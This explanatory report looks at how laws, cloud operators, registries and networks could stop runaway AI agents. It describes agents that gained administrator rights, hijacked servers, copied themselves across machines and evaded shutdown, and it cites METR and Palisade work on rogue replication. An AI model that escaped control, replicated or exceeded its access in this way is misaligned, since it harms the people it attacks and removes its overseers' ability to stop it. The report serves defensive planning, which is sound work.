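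An AI agent may be harder to stop this way. OpenAI's agents switched channels when one failed, so a list of addresses could be out of date the same day. A court order works best against an operator who depends on fixed domains or servers, and the companies that control them must be within the court's jurisdiction. English courts can also make urgent orders without notice, including against unknown persons.

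### Computer-misuse law and the hack back

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US computer-crime law, makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The maximum sentence is one year in prison for a simple first offence and five years in more serious cases. Deliberately damaging a computer by sending it code or commands can bring ten years. "Damage" includes making a system or its data unavailable, so switching off a server counts.

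The CFAA exempts the authorised work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but it has no such exemption for victims. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the CFAA and the 2015 Act have traditionally barred private firms from actions such as flooding an attacker's servers with traffic, deploying retaliatory malware and secretly entering the attacker's systems. The Justice Department also advises victims not to hack back, partly because attackers often work from other victims' computers. OpenAI's agents worked in this way at Modal.

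In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must design their work to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. The policy probably doesn't cover someone who enters a server to stop an agent, because their aim is to interrupt an attack. It also doesn't bind state or foreign prosecutors, and the server's owner can still sue.

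The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has no defence for good-faith research or for stopping an attack. Unauthorised access can bring up to two years in prison, and impairing a computer up to ten. Enforcement may be more lenient than the text. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who admitted to a senior police officer that they had accessed a criminal's network. The officer told them not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups point out that nobody can get insurance or instruct staff on the basis of such an assurance.

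The British government announced in May 2026 that it would amend the Act but had not yet published a draft, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. The change is to come in a National Security Bill, which the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still calls "forthcoming".

People briefed on the plan told The Record that the new defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop when they found an apparent flaw, without confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and about 300 people, or 0.4 percent of the sector's workforce, hold it. They would have to do the scanning themselves, so it is unclear whether the defence would cover an AI agent working for them. Entering an attacker's server would remain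 a crime.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to make intentional unauthorised access to computer systems a crime, at least where someone breaches a security measure and the case is not minor. Some states have added protection for security researchers, including Belgium in 2023 and Portugal in late 2025, both on condition that the researcher reports the flaw promptly. These protections help people who find weaknesses and want the owner to fix them, but are poorly suited to someone trying to disable an attacker's machine.

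### Licensing private disruption

American politicians have become more supportive of private action against hackers. The March 2026 national cyber strategy promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks, though the Center for Cybersecurity Policy quotes an official as saying this did not mean hack back or letters of marque. Those letters were government licences that let private ships attack a foreign state's vessels, and the United States last issued them in 1815, according to Lawfare.

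Two bills, neither of which has become law, would revive letters of marque for computer crime. Representative David Schweikert introduced one in August 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reported no action on it. Senator Mike Lee introduced the other, the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, on 15 July 2026. It would let the president license private parties to disrupt foreign cyberattacks, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026).

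On 12 August, President Trump set up a more controlled programme through the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It lets vetted American companies spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt them. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes this as a break with the historical ban on companies hacking back, but the companies act for the government. Each must sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which may demand a bond of at least $1 million. Officials must approve every operation in writing. A victim can pay a participating company to propose an operation, but cannot start one.

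The programme would not have helped in July, because it targets foreign cybercrime groups that are not part of a foreign government, and the agents came from an American developer and ran on a machine rented from an American cloud company. A participant that found it was affecting a computer in the United States, or one controlled by an American, would have to stop at once and notify the government. The programme could apply to a foreign gang running an open-weight model. Even then, several agencies must first check that the operation would not disrupt their own work, and the memorandum sets no deadline for approval.

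The offensive cyber program may also attract few capable companies. Its operating procedures were due by 11 October, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Four days later, the administration was still recruiting leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect participants, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) expects executives at firms that can work at scale to avoid such ill-defined legal risks. Foreign law is one of these risks, because US approval does not make an operation lawful in the country where the server is located.

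### Agreeing together not to serve someone

An attacker suspended by one cloud company may open an account with another, so providers may want to agree on a common blocklist. A company deciding alone is generally free to refuse a customer, but an agreement among competitors to refuse one can break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. Courts condemn some group boycotts outright, chiefly where the participants have market power or control something a rival needs to compete. For other boycotts, they weigh the benefits against the harms. A brief, well-documented refusal to host an attack should fare well under that test, but a firm cut off by mistake could still sue.

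The 2015 Act lets competitors exchange threat indicators, and help one another investigate or mitigate a threat, without breaking antitrust law. It does not permit "boycotting", so it is safer for one provider to send its evidence to the others and for each to decide alone how to respond under its own contracts. This adds little delay if each provider has someone on duty who can decide. Even if the Act lapses, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said since 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

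EU and UK law also forbid agreements that restrict competition, with exemptions for those whose benefits outweigh the harm. British ministers can exclude an agreement from the UK rules for compelling reasons of public policy. They did this in March 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. Such an order takes days at best, so ministers would need to draft one for AI emergencies in advance.

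### Worked example: a password to the agent's server

Suppose a researcher finds a server password in a public code repository, and other evidence shows that a runaway agent is launching attacks from that server. A cloud company owns the server, and the customer renting it is not answering email. Nobody has given the researcher permission to access it.

| Action | United States | United Kingdom |
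|---|---|---|
| Read and save the public file containing the password | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| Log in and read what is there | CFAA offence | Offence of unauthorised access |
| Log in and copy the agent's logs or tools | Same offence, more serious if the information is worth over $5,000 | Same offence, and perhaps a breach of data-protection law |
| Stop the agent, change the password or shut down the server | CFAA damage offence, up to ten years | Offence of impairing a computer, up to ten years |
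| Report the password privately to the customer, the cloud company or the police | Lawful | Lawful |

Checking that the password works means logging in, so the researcher should report it as untested. The researcher should tell the cloud company first, because it can confirm the problem from its own records and suspend the server. A useful report includes the server's address, the times of the attacks, and the place where the password appeared. Posting the password publicly would be reckless, since others could use it. In the UK it might also be a crime, if the researcher thought someone was likely to use it to commit an offence.

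Consent changes most of these answers. The customer can authorise the researcher to log in, copy the logs and stop the agent, and the cloud company may be able to do so if its contract allows it. The permission should be in writing and cover each of those steps, because permission to look does not include permission to switch anything off. If the agent has stolen a password belonging to the researcher's own employer, the employer can revoke it without anyone else's permission.

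### The case for and against an emergency exception

The main argument for letting outsiders act is speed. Anyone who had noticed the agents on the Modal server before the break-in, but couldn't reach Modal or its customer, would have had to watch without intervening. In section 2702, Congress already lets private companies disclose data when they judge that a life is in danger. It could likewise allow outsiders to take a simple, reversible step against a server that is plainly attacking others.

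Existing legal defences offer private parties only weak protection. In 2001 the US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may accept a necessity defence that no statute provides. German law is more generous. Its criminal code excuses a proportionate act that averts an immediate danger to life, property or another legal interest, if there is no other way to avert it. A defendant would still have to persuade a court afterwards that the act met those conditions.

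Opponents worry about mistakes and abuse. Bloomberg Government lists harm to innocent people and disruption of ongoing investigations among the risks of letting private parties pursue attackers. For example, a researcher might shut down a hospital's hijacked server or erase the logs that would have identified the operator. In the House of Lords in March 2026, an opponent of a proposed defence for researchers argued that it could let people with "malevolent intent" escape punishment (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The Record notes that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and that none has reported trouble convicting criminals as a result. That is a good answer to the objection about research, but those countries have not tried a general right to disable other people's computers.

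The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 but never passed, would have given victims a defence to CFAA charges for going outside their own networks to identify or disrupt an attacker. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and would not have been allowed to destroy data on other people's computers. The bill would have protected only victims, so it would not have helped the researcher with the password.

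Researchers can also achieve a lot by working through the authorities. In 2019 the security firm Avast found a flaw in the control system of a malicious program called Retadup. It told the French police, because most of the control servers were in France. With a prosecutor's approval, the police replaced the control server with one that made infected machines delete the program, which disinfected more than 850,000 of them. But the operation began in July, four months after Avast contacted the police, and a delay that long would be too late to stop an agent that finishes its work in a weekend.

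The strongest reason to doubt an exception is that it would give outsiders little protection in the cases where they most need it. If a server belongs to a responsive American cloud company, calling the company is nearly as fast as logging in, and its staff can see whose machine it is. An outsider is more likely to be the only one able to act when the host ignores complaints, but many such hosts are abroad, where a change to US law would be no defence. An exception would therefore help in a fairly small set of cases, mainly those involving domestic servers whose owners and hosts cannot be reached overnight.

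For those cases a legislature could reasonably allow a reversible pause, as long as it required a documented attempt to reach the owner and the host, immediate notice to the authorities, no copying or deletion of data, and compensation for a mistaken shutdown. Having a prosecutor or judge on call around the clock who could approve a pause within an hour would be better still, because it would keep most of the speed and add a second opinion on whether the server really is the attacker's.

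## Cloud and data-centre operators: suspending computing power

A cloud operator can lawfully do what the researcher with the password could not, because it owns the server. Staff can disconnect a server within minutes of deciding to. The decision takes longer, because operators mostly can't see what their customers are running and a mistake would take an innocent business offline.

### From signal to suspension

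The first signal is often an abuse report from a victim or a researcher. The operator's own systems may also detect signs such as a burst of outgoing connections or a stolen payment card. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could copy themselves from server to server. Their Palisade Research paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, lists large file transfers, unusual use of AI chips, newly started model-serving programs and network scanning as visible signs. But AI companies move large models and start such programs every day, so these signs are rarely conclusive.

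Staff then look up which account held the server's address at the time of the attack, and call the customer's security contact. The customer may not know that someone has hijacked its account, or may explain that the traffic is an authorised test. The call needs a time limit, because if an attack is under way and nobody answers within, say, half an hour, waiting longer mostly helps the attacker.

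Meanwhile the operator saves the connection logs and a record of which credentials started the machine. Copying the disk can wait until the machine is off the network. Switching the machine off too early would erase its working memory, which may hold the agent's instructions and any keys it has stolen.

The mildest measure is throttling, which caps a customer's traffic, spending or number of machines. It is appropriate when the evidence is weak, but an agent can steal passwords with very little bandwidth. Isolation blocks a machine's network traffic but leaves the machine running, which stops the attack, preserves the evidence and is easy to undo. Suspension disables the whole account, which becomes necessary when the agent has credentials that let it start a new machine after losing one. The operator also has to cancel temporary credentials, which can keep working after someone changes the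 password behind them, and look for other accounts with the same payment card or contact details.

### What the contracts allow

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to any third party. The wording comes from ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a page in a database that tracks companies' terms. The customer gets no credit for the downtime, and AWS may end the agreement if a fixable problem remains after 30 days. A Google clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Emergency Security Issues Clause in Contracts* permits automatic suspension in an "Emergency Security Issue", but only "to the minimum extent required, and of the minimum duration".

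The clauses differ on whom they protect. The AWS wording covers danger to anyone. Google's emergency clause covers disruption of Google's services and network, disruption of other people's use of them, and unauthorised access to them. An agent on a Google server that attacked an outside company would probably break Google's usage rules but might not meet the test for automatic suspension. Google has since changed other parts of its terms. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) notes that Google widened its grounds for suspension in September, and ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* reports that Google explicitly extended its usage restrictions to AI agents in October.

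Many cloud customers are platforms with their own users. AWS requires these platforms to immediately suspend any user they know is breaking the rules. A platform can often remove one bad user when AWS could only shut down the whole platform, so if someone at the platform can be reached, calling them directly may do less damage.

### How long suspensions have taken

Cloud companies rarely publish when they received a complaint and when they acted on it. The published timings come mostly from cases that did not involve AI agents, and range from minutes to weeks.

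Automatic restrictions are the fastest. When a customer accidentally publishes credentials on the code host GitHub, AWS blocks anyone from using them for certain actions, such as starting new servers, but leaves the rest of the account running. When researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks planted such credentials in 2023, AWS restricted them within minutes.

Deliberately suspending a known customer takes much longer. In January 2021 AWS suspended the social network Parler over violent posts, after raising such posts with the company for weeks and then giving it a little over a day's notice. AWS preserved Parler's data so that the company could move. Parler was back online with another host about five weeks later, but an AI agent with a stolen payment card could switch hosts in an afternoon.

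Acting quickly leads to more false alarms. In 2019 an automated system at the cloud company DigitalOcean, built to catch cryptocurrency mining, locked the account of a two-person French company that had briefly started about ten extra servers for a data job. DigitalOcean restored the account, locked it again by mistake, and restored it a second time only after a founder complained publicly. From outside, a replicating AI agent would also look roughly like ten new servers started in quick succession. Automatic systems should therefore throttle or isolate suspicious accounts and leave suspension to a person who can be reached at any hour.

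### What an operator can see without reading customers' data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and providers' privacy policies to establish what cloud companies know about their customers.

| Information | Do operators collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, login locations | Yes | Often, with false details |
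| Hardware rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Generally not, by design | Operators don't normally inspect it |

The measurements in the middle rows can show what kind of work a machine is doing. Heim and colleagues report that software trained on such measurements has told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt it would be as accurate in a working data centre, where hardware and software vary more, and note that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. At that rate, a provider that checked 10,000 harmless workloads would wrongly flag 500 of them. That might be acceptable for deciding which machines a person checks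 first, but not for suspending anyone.

Harmful work also does not always look unusual. The application that the agents took over at Modal in July ran code submitted by anyone on the internet, so strange code was normal there, as Moyo (2026) reports in *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve*. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that AI systems that search for software flaws may not use enough computing power to stand out. It also questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable.

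### What identity checks add

Banks must verify who their customers are, and several proposals would apply the same "know your customer" rule to cloud providers. In an emergency, an operator that has verified a customer's identity knows whom to call. Verification also helps staff find a suspect's other accounts, keep a banned customer from returning under a new name, and tell investigators later who rented the machine.

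Most proposals, however, concern customers who might train a very powerful model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers log all use and refuse unverified customers computing power above a set threshold. Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run large enough to trigger a 2023 US reporting rule, since revoked, would occupy about 60,000 of the best chips of the time for 90 days. The smaller models in Palisade's tests ran on a single older chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour, so a check designed to catch large training runs would miss a customer running one of them.

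Extending full checks to everyone who rents even one chip would burden students and small firms, and put many more identity documents at risk of theft. It seems better to require a working phone number and a verified means of payment from all customers, with stricter checks as their usage grows. This would slow an agent that has to open dozens of accounts, but it would do much less against a person who lends the agent a real name or a customer who divides the work into small amounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that someone refused by one provider can split the work among several providers or countries.

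### Proposals for an emergency

Heim and colleagues wrote mainly about enforcing rules on large developers, but one of their examples is an emergency in which a provider disables an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. They judged suspending an account "highly feasible" and already "widely used". They judged that a provider could not shut down a particular model wherever it runs, because it would need to look at customers' code or data. So an operator can close every account it knows an agent is using, but can't easily search its servers for accounts it doesn't know about.

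*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes that compute providers, with help from the authorities, continuously monitor their clusters for signs of rogue replication. Providers could then suspend or restrict the hardware that the models need to spread. The paper credits both ideas to Somani and colleagues and covers each in about a sentence. Zhang and colleagues don't say who would raise the alarm or how quickly the other providers would have to respond.

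Gruetzemacher writes that suspension is most useful during the short "self-exfiltration window" just after a system escapes, when it has no spare copies and still depends on computers that somebody can identify. Closing one account then may end the incident, while doing so later removes only one of many copies.

Some governments want the authority to take over a cloud provider's systems in an emergency. The Carnegie Endowment's *Government Intervention in Extremis* (2022) warns that officials unfamiliar with those systems might mismanage the recovery and prolong an outage. That is a good reason for officials to tell the operator what has to stop and let its staff work out how.

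### The arithmetic of self-replicating agents

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes AI agents that acquire money and computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to these agents multiplying to large numbers, and thought they could probably use shell companies to get past basic identity checks. Models at the time could not carry out the whole process.

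By May 2026, AI models could copy themselves onto other machines, at least when the targets were easy. Air and colleagues gave a small open-weight model a single instruction, and it spread from one rented machine through three more, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers had deliberately made the target machines weak, told the model where to find them and equipped them with chips that could run it. In separate trials, the same model completed a single copy in a third of the attempts where it didn't refuse the task. Few machines on the open internet have suitable chips and are also easy to break into, and Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main bottleneck. An agent with money could avoid this bottleneck by renting machines.

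Air and colleagues write that there is "no single off switch" once copies are running at several companies. Suppose five hosts each have an independent 90 percent chance of removing every copy on their servers. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. In the other 41 percent of cases, at least one copy survives and can start again. For the overall chance to reach 90 percent, each host would need to succeed about 98 percent of the time.

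A second sweep is an easier way to improve the odds. If every host that failed gets another independent 90 percent chance, and the agent hasn't spread in the meantime, the chance that all five hosts succeed rises from 59 to 95 percent. In practice, failures will often share a cause, such as a warning that omits one of the agent's disguises. Shared causes raise the chance that all five succeed on the first sweep above 59 percent, but they also make a second sweep with the same warning nearly useless.

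The other calculation is how quickly hosts must remove copies. If copies double every 12 hours when nobody interferes, each copy produces on average ln 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.058, new copies an hour, which is one every 17.3 hours. The doubling time is shorter than this because the new copies also copy themselves. The number of copies falls only if hosts remove the average copy within about 17 hours, before it has replaced itself. The table assumes that hosts are equally likely to find a copy at any moment of its life.

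| Average time until removal | What happens to the number of copies |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | Doubles every 43 hours |
| 17.3 hours | Stays level |
| 12 hours | Halves every 27 hours |
| 6 hours | Halves every 6.4 hours |

A few slow hosts can dominate the average removal time. Suppose nine in ten copies land on hosts that remove them in two hours, and the tenth lands on a host that takes ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time for a company to detect an intrusion. The average is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 240, or 25.8 hours, and the population grows. Even if the fast hosts removed copies instantly, the average would still be 24 hours, which is too long. Cutting the slow hosts' time from ten days to six would be enough to stop the growth. A coordinator with a spare hour should therefore spend it trying to reach a host that hasn't responded.

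The twelve-hour figure is only an illustration. If every copy made another each hour, which is the slower end of Palisade's range, hosts would have about 87 minutes. No agent could keep up that rate for long, because it would run out of usable machines, but a burst at that speed could be over before a human had read the first abuse report.

### Where suspension fails

Hijacked accounts are probably the most common problem. The agent's activity appears under the name of a real business that has passed every identity check, and suspending the account punishes the victim. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims left with six-figure cloud bills after attackers took over their accounts to run AI models, and an underground market in the credentials needed to do this. Those credentials are unlikely to run short. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands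 of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a single criminal operation used a team of agents to compromise thousands of credentials in that time.

Such attacks are also getting faster and more frequent. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, by Muncaster (2026), describes a lone attacker who did weeks of work in 72 hours. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, by McCarthy and Ramati (2026) of the security firm Wiz, reports a surge in cloud intrusions in November.

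In these cases it is better to withdraw the stolen credentials and isolate any machines started with them, so that the rest of the customer's service keeps running. Staff have to find all of them, though, and an intruder may use several logins. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an intrusion that involved eight AWS identities (separate logins for people or programs) in four accounts over 16 days.

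Under a contract quoted in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses*, AWS can immediately suspend accounts sold through a reseller but notifies only the reseller, which is solely responsible for telling the customer. AWS may not know who the end customer is, and a hospital that bought its service this way might not learn why its systems stopped until the reseller's office opens. Resellers should keep a phone number that someone answers at night, and the cloud company should test it.

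Cloud operators can't suspend privately owned hardware. Their billing records don't cover a server in someone's own building, and some of the models that replicated in Palisade's tests are small enough to run on a powerful home computer. An agent on such a machine may still call a model hosted elsewhere. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents to the account behind those calls, including calls to open-weight models served by a hosting company, so that the company hosting the model can cut the agent off. The method doesn't work if the agent's operator also runs the model. Responders can then act only on the agent's network connection or the systems it is attacking.

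Foreign hosts may be willing to help, and most large ones have an abuse desk. A minority ignore complaints, and a few advertise that they do. The slow-host calculation applies to these hosts because a single host that never acts can keep a population of agents running. Other operators can still block traffic from that host to their own customers, which protects those customers but leaves the agents running.

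Suspension can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the attack. One account may run a hospital's appointment system as well as the machine that an intruder has taken over, and Gruetzemacher's stronger measures would shut down whole cloud regions, cutting off every customer in them. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and more than 600,000 members lost online access to their accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered partly because it kept backups with another provider. Operators can reduce the risk by marking accounts that support medical care or other essential services, and requiring a phone call and a senior engineer's approval before anyone suspends one. Staff should still be able to isolate a single machine without that approval, because otherwise an intruder could use a marked account to delay being shut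 down.

### When the lab is the largest customer

AI developers are the hardest customers to suspend. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced research took place at or with the largest cloud companies, through ties such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. A cloud company that suspends such a customer on a false alarm could lose a lot of revenue and damage its own investment, and it would probably know less about the system than the developer does. Where the cloud company developed the model itself, as Google did with Gemini, no separate company controls the computing power.

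The operator still has choices short of suspending the lab. It can isolate one research cluster and leave the servers that answer the public's questions running. It can refuse to start new machines for an hour, or save logs that the lab might later need. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) explains that clouds supply the logging and access-control services used to spot and investigate incidents, so the operator may already hold useful records. Records outside the lab's control would be valuable if an agent had gained administrator rights inside the lab, as OpenAI's agents did on one research cluster in July. Because an agent might have those rights, the operator should also confirm by telephone any instruction from the lab to lift a restriction, and keep a cut-off that the lab's administrator accounts can't override.

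An operator could run one check without knowing anything about the model. A lab could declare in advance that a test cluster should have no internet connection, and the operator, which already meters traffic in and out, could alert both companies when it detects any. The check would miss an agent that left through a service with legitimate internet access, but it would take little effort, and an alarm would be hard to dismiss. Billing records could help afterwards, when the lab has to find every running version of a model, as OpenAI did in July. They list every machine that somebody has to check, though not which model each one is running.

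All of this is much easier to agree on before an emergency. The contract could name the people on each side who may order a cluster's isolation, set the evidence they need, and protect the operator from claims if it acts in good faith but turns out to be wrong. The operator's representative should come from its security staff, since an account manager has a strong incentive to delay. If the lab objects while an attack on others is continuing, the operator can isolate the cluster under its ordinary terms and inform the authorities. It is uncertain whether an operator would do this to its largest customer, and no published case has tested it.

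## Platforms, network operators and payment firms: blocking accounts, traffic and money

An agent on a computer that no cloud company controls still depends on other people's services. It may fetch tools from a code host, reach its targets through internet providers, and pay for more machines by card or in cryptocurrency. The companies that run those services can often cut the agent off without knowing where it runs.

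### Removing files and suspending accounts

A package registry is a public library of ready-made code that programs download automatically, often every time a developer rebuilds them. Two of the largest are npm, which GitHub owns and which serves JavaScript, and PyPI, which serves Python. Model hubs such as Hugging Face distribute AI models in a similar way. Someone who slips malicious code into a popular package can reach thousands of machines within an hour, and an AI agent looking for credentials could do the same.

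Staff usually act on a report from a user or from a security firm that scans new uploads. They check the code and quarantine it, which stops downloads but keeps the files for investigators. They then suspend the account behind it and revoke its publishing credentials, so the attacker can't upload another version. Finally, they restore the latest clean version and warn the people who downloaded the bad one.

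The cases below come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack*, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), and Arghire's *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (2026).

| Case | What the attacker did | Time until removal | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
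| LiteLLM, PyPI, March 2026 | Added malware to a popular package | 2 h 32 min | Over 119,000 |
| telnyx, PyPI, March 2026 | Added malware to a popular package | 3 h 42 min | No figure |
| axios, npm, March 2026 | Added malware to two versions of a very popular package | 2 h 53 min and 2 h 15 min | No figure |
| privacy-filter, Hugging Face, May 2026 | Posted a fake copy of an OpenAI model | Within a day of discovery | About 244,000, mostly fake |
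| MALFEX, npm, from August 2023 | Published eight new malicious packages | About three years for the campaign | 40,000 |

PyPI received the first report about LiteLLM 79 minutes after the upload and acted 72 minutes later. Downloads averaged nearly 800 a minute, and roughly half of them probably came after that first report. With telnyx, a quarantine system acted automatically once enough trusted reporters had flagged the package. That took almost two hours from the first report, so automation did not make PyPI faster in this case.

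The axios attack moved faster than any registry could have responded. According to VentureBeat, the first infection came after 89 seconds, and a security firm's scanner flagged the malware after six minutes. Datadog Security Labs found that the attacker also controlled a maintainer's npm and GitHub accounts and used them to delete warnings that other people had posted on the project's page. A code host should therefore suspend a hijacked account early and post its own warning where the account holder can't remove it.

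Downloaders can protect themselves with a "dependency cooldown", a setting PyPI recommends that ignores any version less than, say, three days old. It would have blocked all three hijacked packages, but not the MALFEX packages, which stayed up much longer. Urgent security fixes need an exemption from the wait, and an attacker might exploit it by disguising malware as a security fix.

The fake privacy filter shows that download counts can be unreliable. It copied the description of a genuine OpenAI release almost word for word and told users to run a script, which installed a password-stealing program on Windows machines. Before Hugging Face disabled it, it topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says those numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two machine-generated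 patterns.

HiddenLayer discovered the model on 7 May and published a first warning that afternoon, while it was still online. Hugging Face had removed it by early the next morning. On 24 April, another account had uploaded six models with a nearly identical script that fetched its instructions from the same web address. A hub that finds a malicious file should search all its other files for the web address that file uses, which takes little time and may turn up related files that nobody has reported.

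Removing a harmless package can cause widespread disruption. In March 2016 a programmer withdrew an 11-line package called left-pad from npm after a dispute, and builds failed at companies around the world until npm restored it about two and a half hours later. An attacker could try to do the same by filing false malware reports. Blocking only the suspect version reduces this risk, because most users can keep using the previous one.

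GitHub has spent much of 2026 making hijacks harder through changes described in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026). A later change concerns a setting that lets a named code repository publish a package without a stored password. If the owner gives up the repository's name, a stranger can claim it and gain its permission to publish. GitHub now cancels such permissions if they are not validated within 48 hours, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

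### Why removal fails on downloaded copies

Removing something from a hosted service cuts off people who need the host every time they use it, but not people who have already downloaded the file. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the fake model's script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it, because taking down the page could not undo the infection.

Some copies do depend on a hosted service, and cutting off that service disables them all. The fake model's script fetched its commands from a page on a public text-sharing site instead of containing the malware itself, so the attacker could change the malware without editing anything on Hugging Face. If the site had deleted the page, every copy not yet run would have become harmless.

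A service can also revoke a stolen password or token that it issued. Each copy works only while the service accepts it, so one revocation disables them all, even if an attacker has spread them to a thousand machines. Code hosts therefore look for leaked credentials automatically. GitHub scans public code for text in the format of known tokens, revokes its own tokens when it finds them and alerts other issuers to theirs. Revocation doesn't remove an intruder who has already used the credential to install something.

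Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can use it without anyone's permission. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the weights of its WizardLM-2 model, then withdrew them within about a day because the team had missed a required safety test. Users had already copied the files and put them back online. A model-hosting site can block exact re-uploads by comparing file fingerprints, but compressing the model or training it a little further produces a file with a different fingerprint.

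Removing a dangerous model from the main hubs still makes it harder to find, and stops programs that download it each time they start. It also affects defenders, because a company that planned to download the model during an emergency, to analyse an intrusion as Hugging Face did in July, might no longer find it there.

### Filtering attack traffic for many sites at once

A content-delivery network runs servers between websites and their visitors. These servers store copies of pages close to readers and can inspect requests before they reach the site. Cloudflare, one of the largest such networks, serves roughly a fifth of all websites, so one new filtering rule can protect millions of them, including many whose owners haven't heard of the problem.

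Network operators can filter out a flood of junk traffic within minutes. On 28 February 2018, GitHub detected a record flood at 17:21 UTC. Five minutes later it routed its traffic through Akamai, a network with enough capacity to absorb the flood, and the site had recovered by 17:30.

Blocking attacks on a software flaw takes longer, because someone has to work out what a malicious request looks like. On 29 November 2025 a researcher privately reported a critical flaw in React, a toolkit behind a large share of modern websites. The developers told large hosting companies first, and Cloudflare had a worldwide filter running on 2 December, three days after the report. React's developers announced the flaw publicly on 3 December, and attacks followed within hours. This quick response depended on the flaw staying secret until the filter was running.

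Filters are a stopgap. Researchers soon found ways to disguise the React attack so that some filters missed it, and an agent could try thousands of disguises in an afternoon. Filters also can't detect attacks on flaws that only the attacker knows about, or protect sites that don't use the network. In the July intrusion, agents sent data through well-known public services, and it would have been hard to block those services without cutting off their ordinary users.

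These filters are useful because they cover many sites, but that also means one mistake can affect many sites at once. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare was changing its systems to inspect larger requests for signs of the React attack. The change triggered a hidden bug, and for about 25 minutes sites that accounted for 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors. Releasing each rule to a small share of traffic first would catch many such bugs, but it would delay the full release by some minutes.

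### Redirecting domains and blocking addresses

Malware often finds its controller through a domain name, which the attacker can point at a new server whenever defenders shut down the old one. A registrar (the company that sold the name) or a registry (the organisation that runs an ending such as .com) can put the name on hold or point it at a sinkhole, a server that defenders control. A sinkhole is usually better because infected machines keep contacting it, which gives defenders a list of victims.

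Since April 2024, contracts with ICANN, the body that oversees domain names, have required registrars to act promptly on well-evidenced reports of malware, botnets and phishing, but they don't set a deadline in hours. A court order can compel action, as it did against the Waledac botnet, but in an emergency companies can often act voluntarily.

On 13 December 2020 the security firm FireEye revealed that spies had hidden malware in updates from the software company SolarWinds. Within about two days FireEye, Microsoft and the registrar GoDaddy had taken over the domain that the malware contacted. They set it to return an address that made many copies of the malware shut down. FireEye warned that this would not remove the intruders from networks where they had already installed other ways in. The intruders had been able to do that for about nine months.

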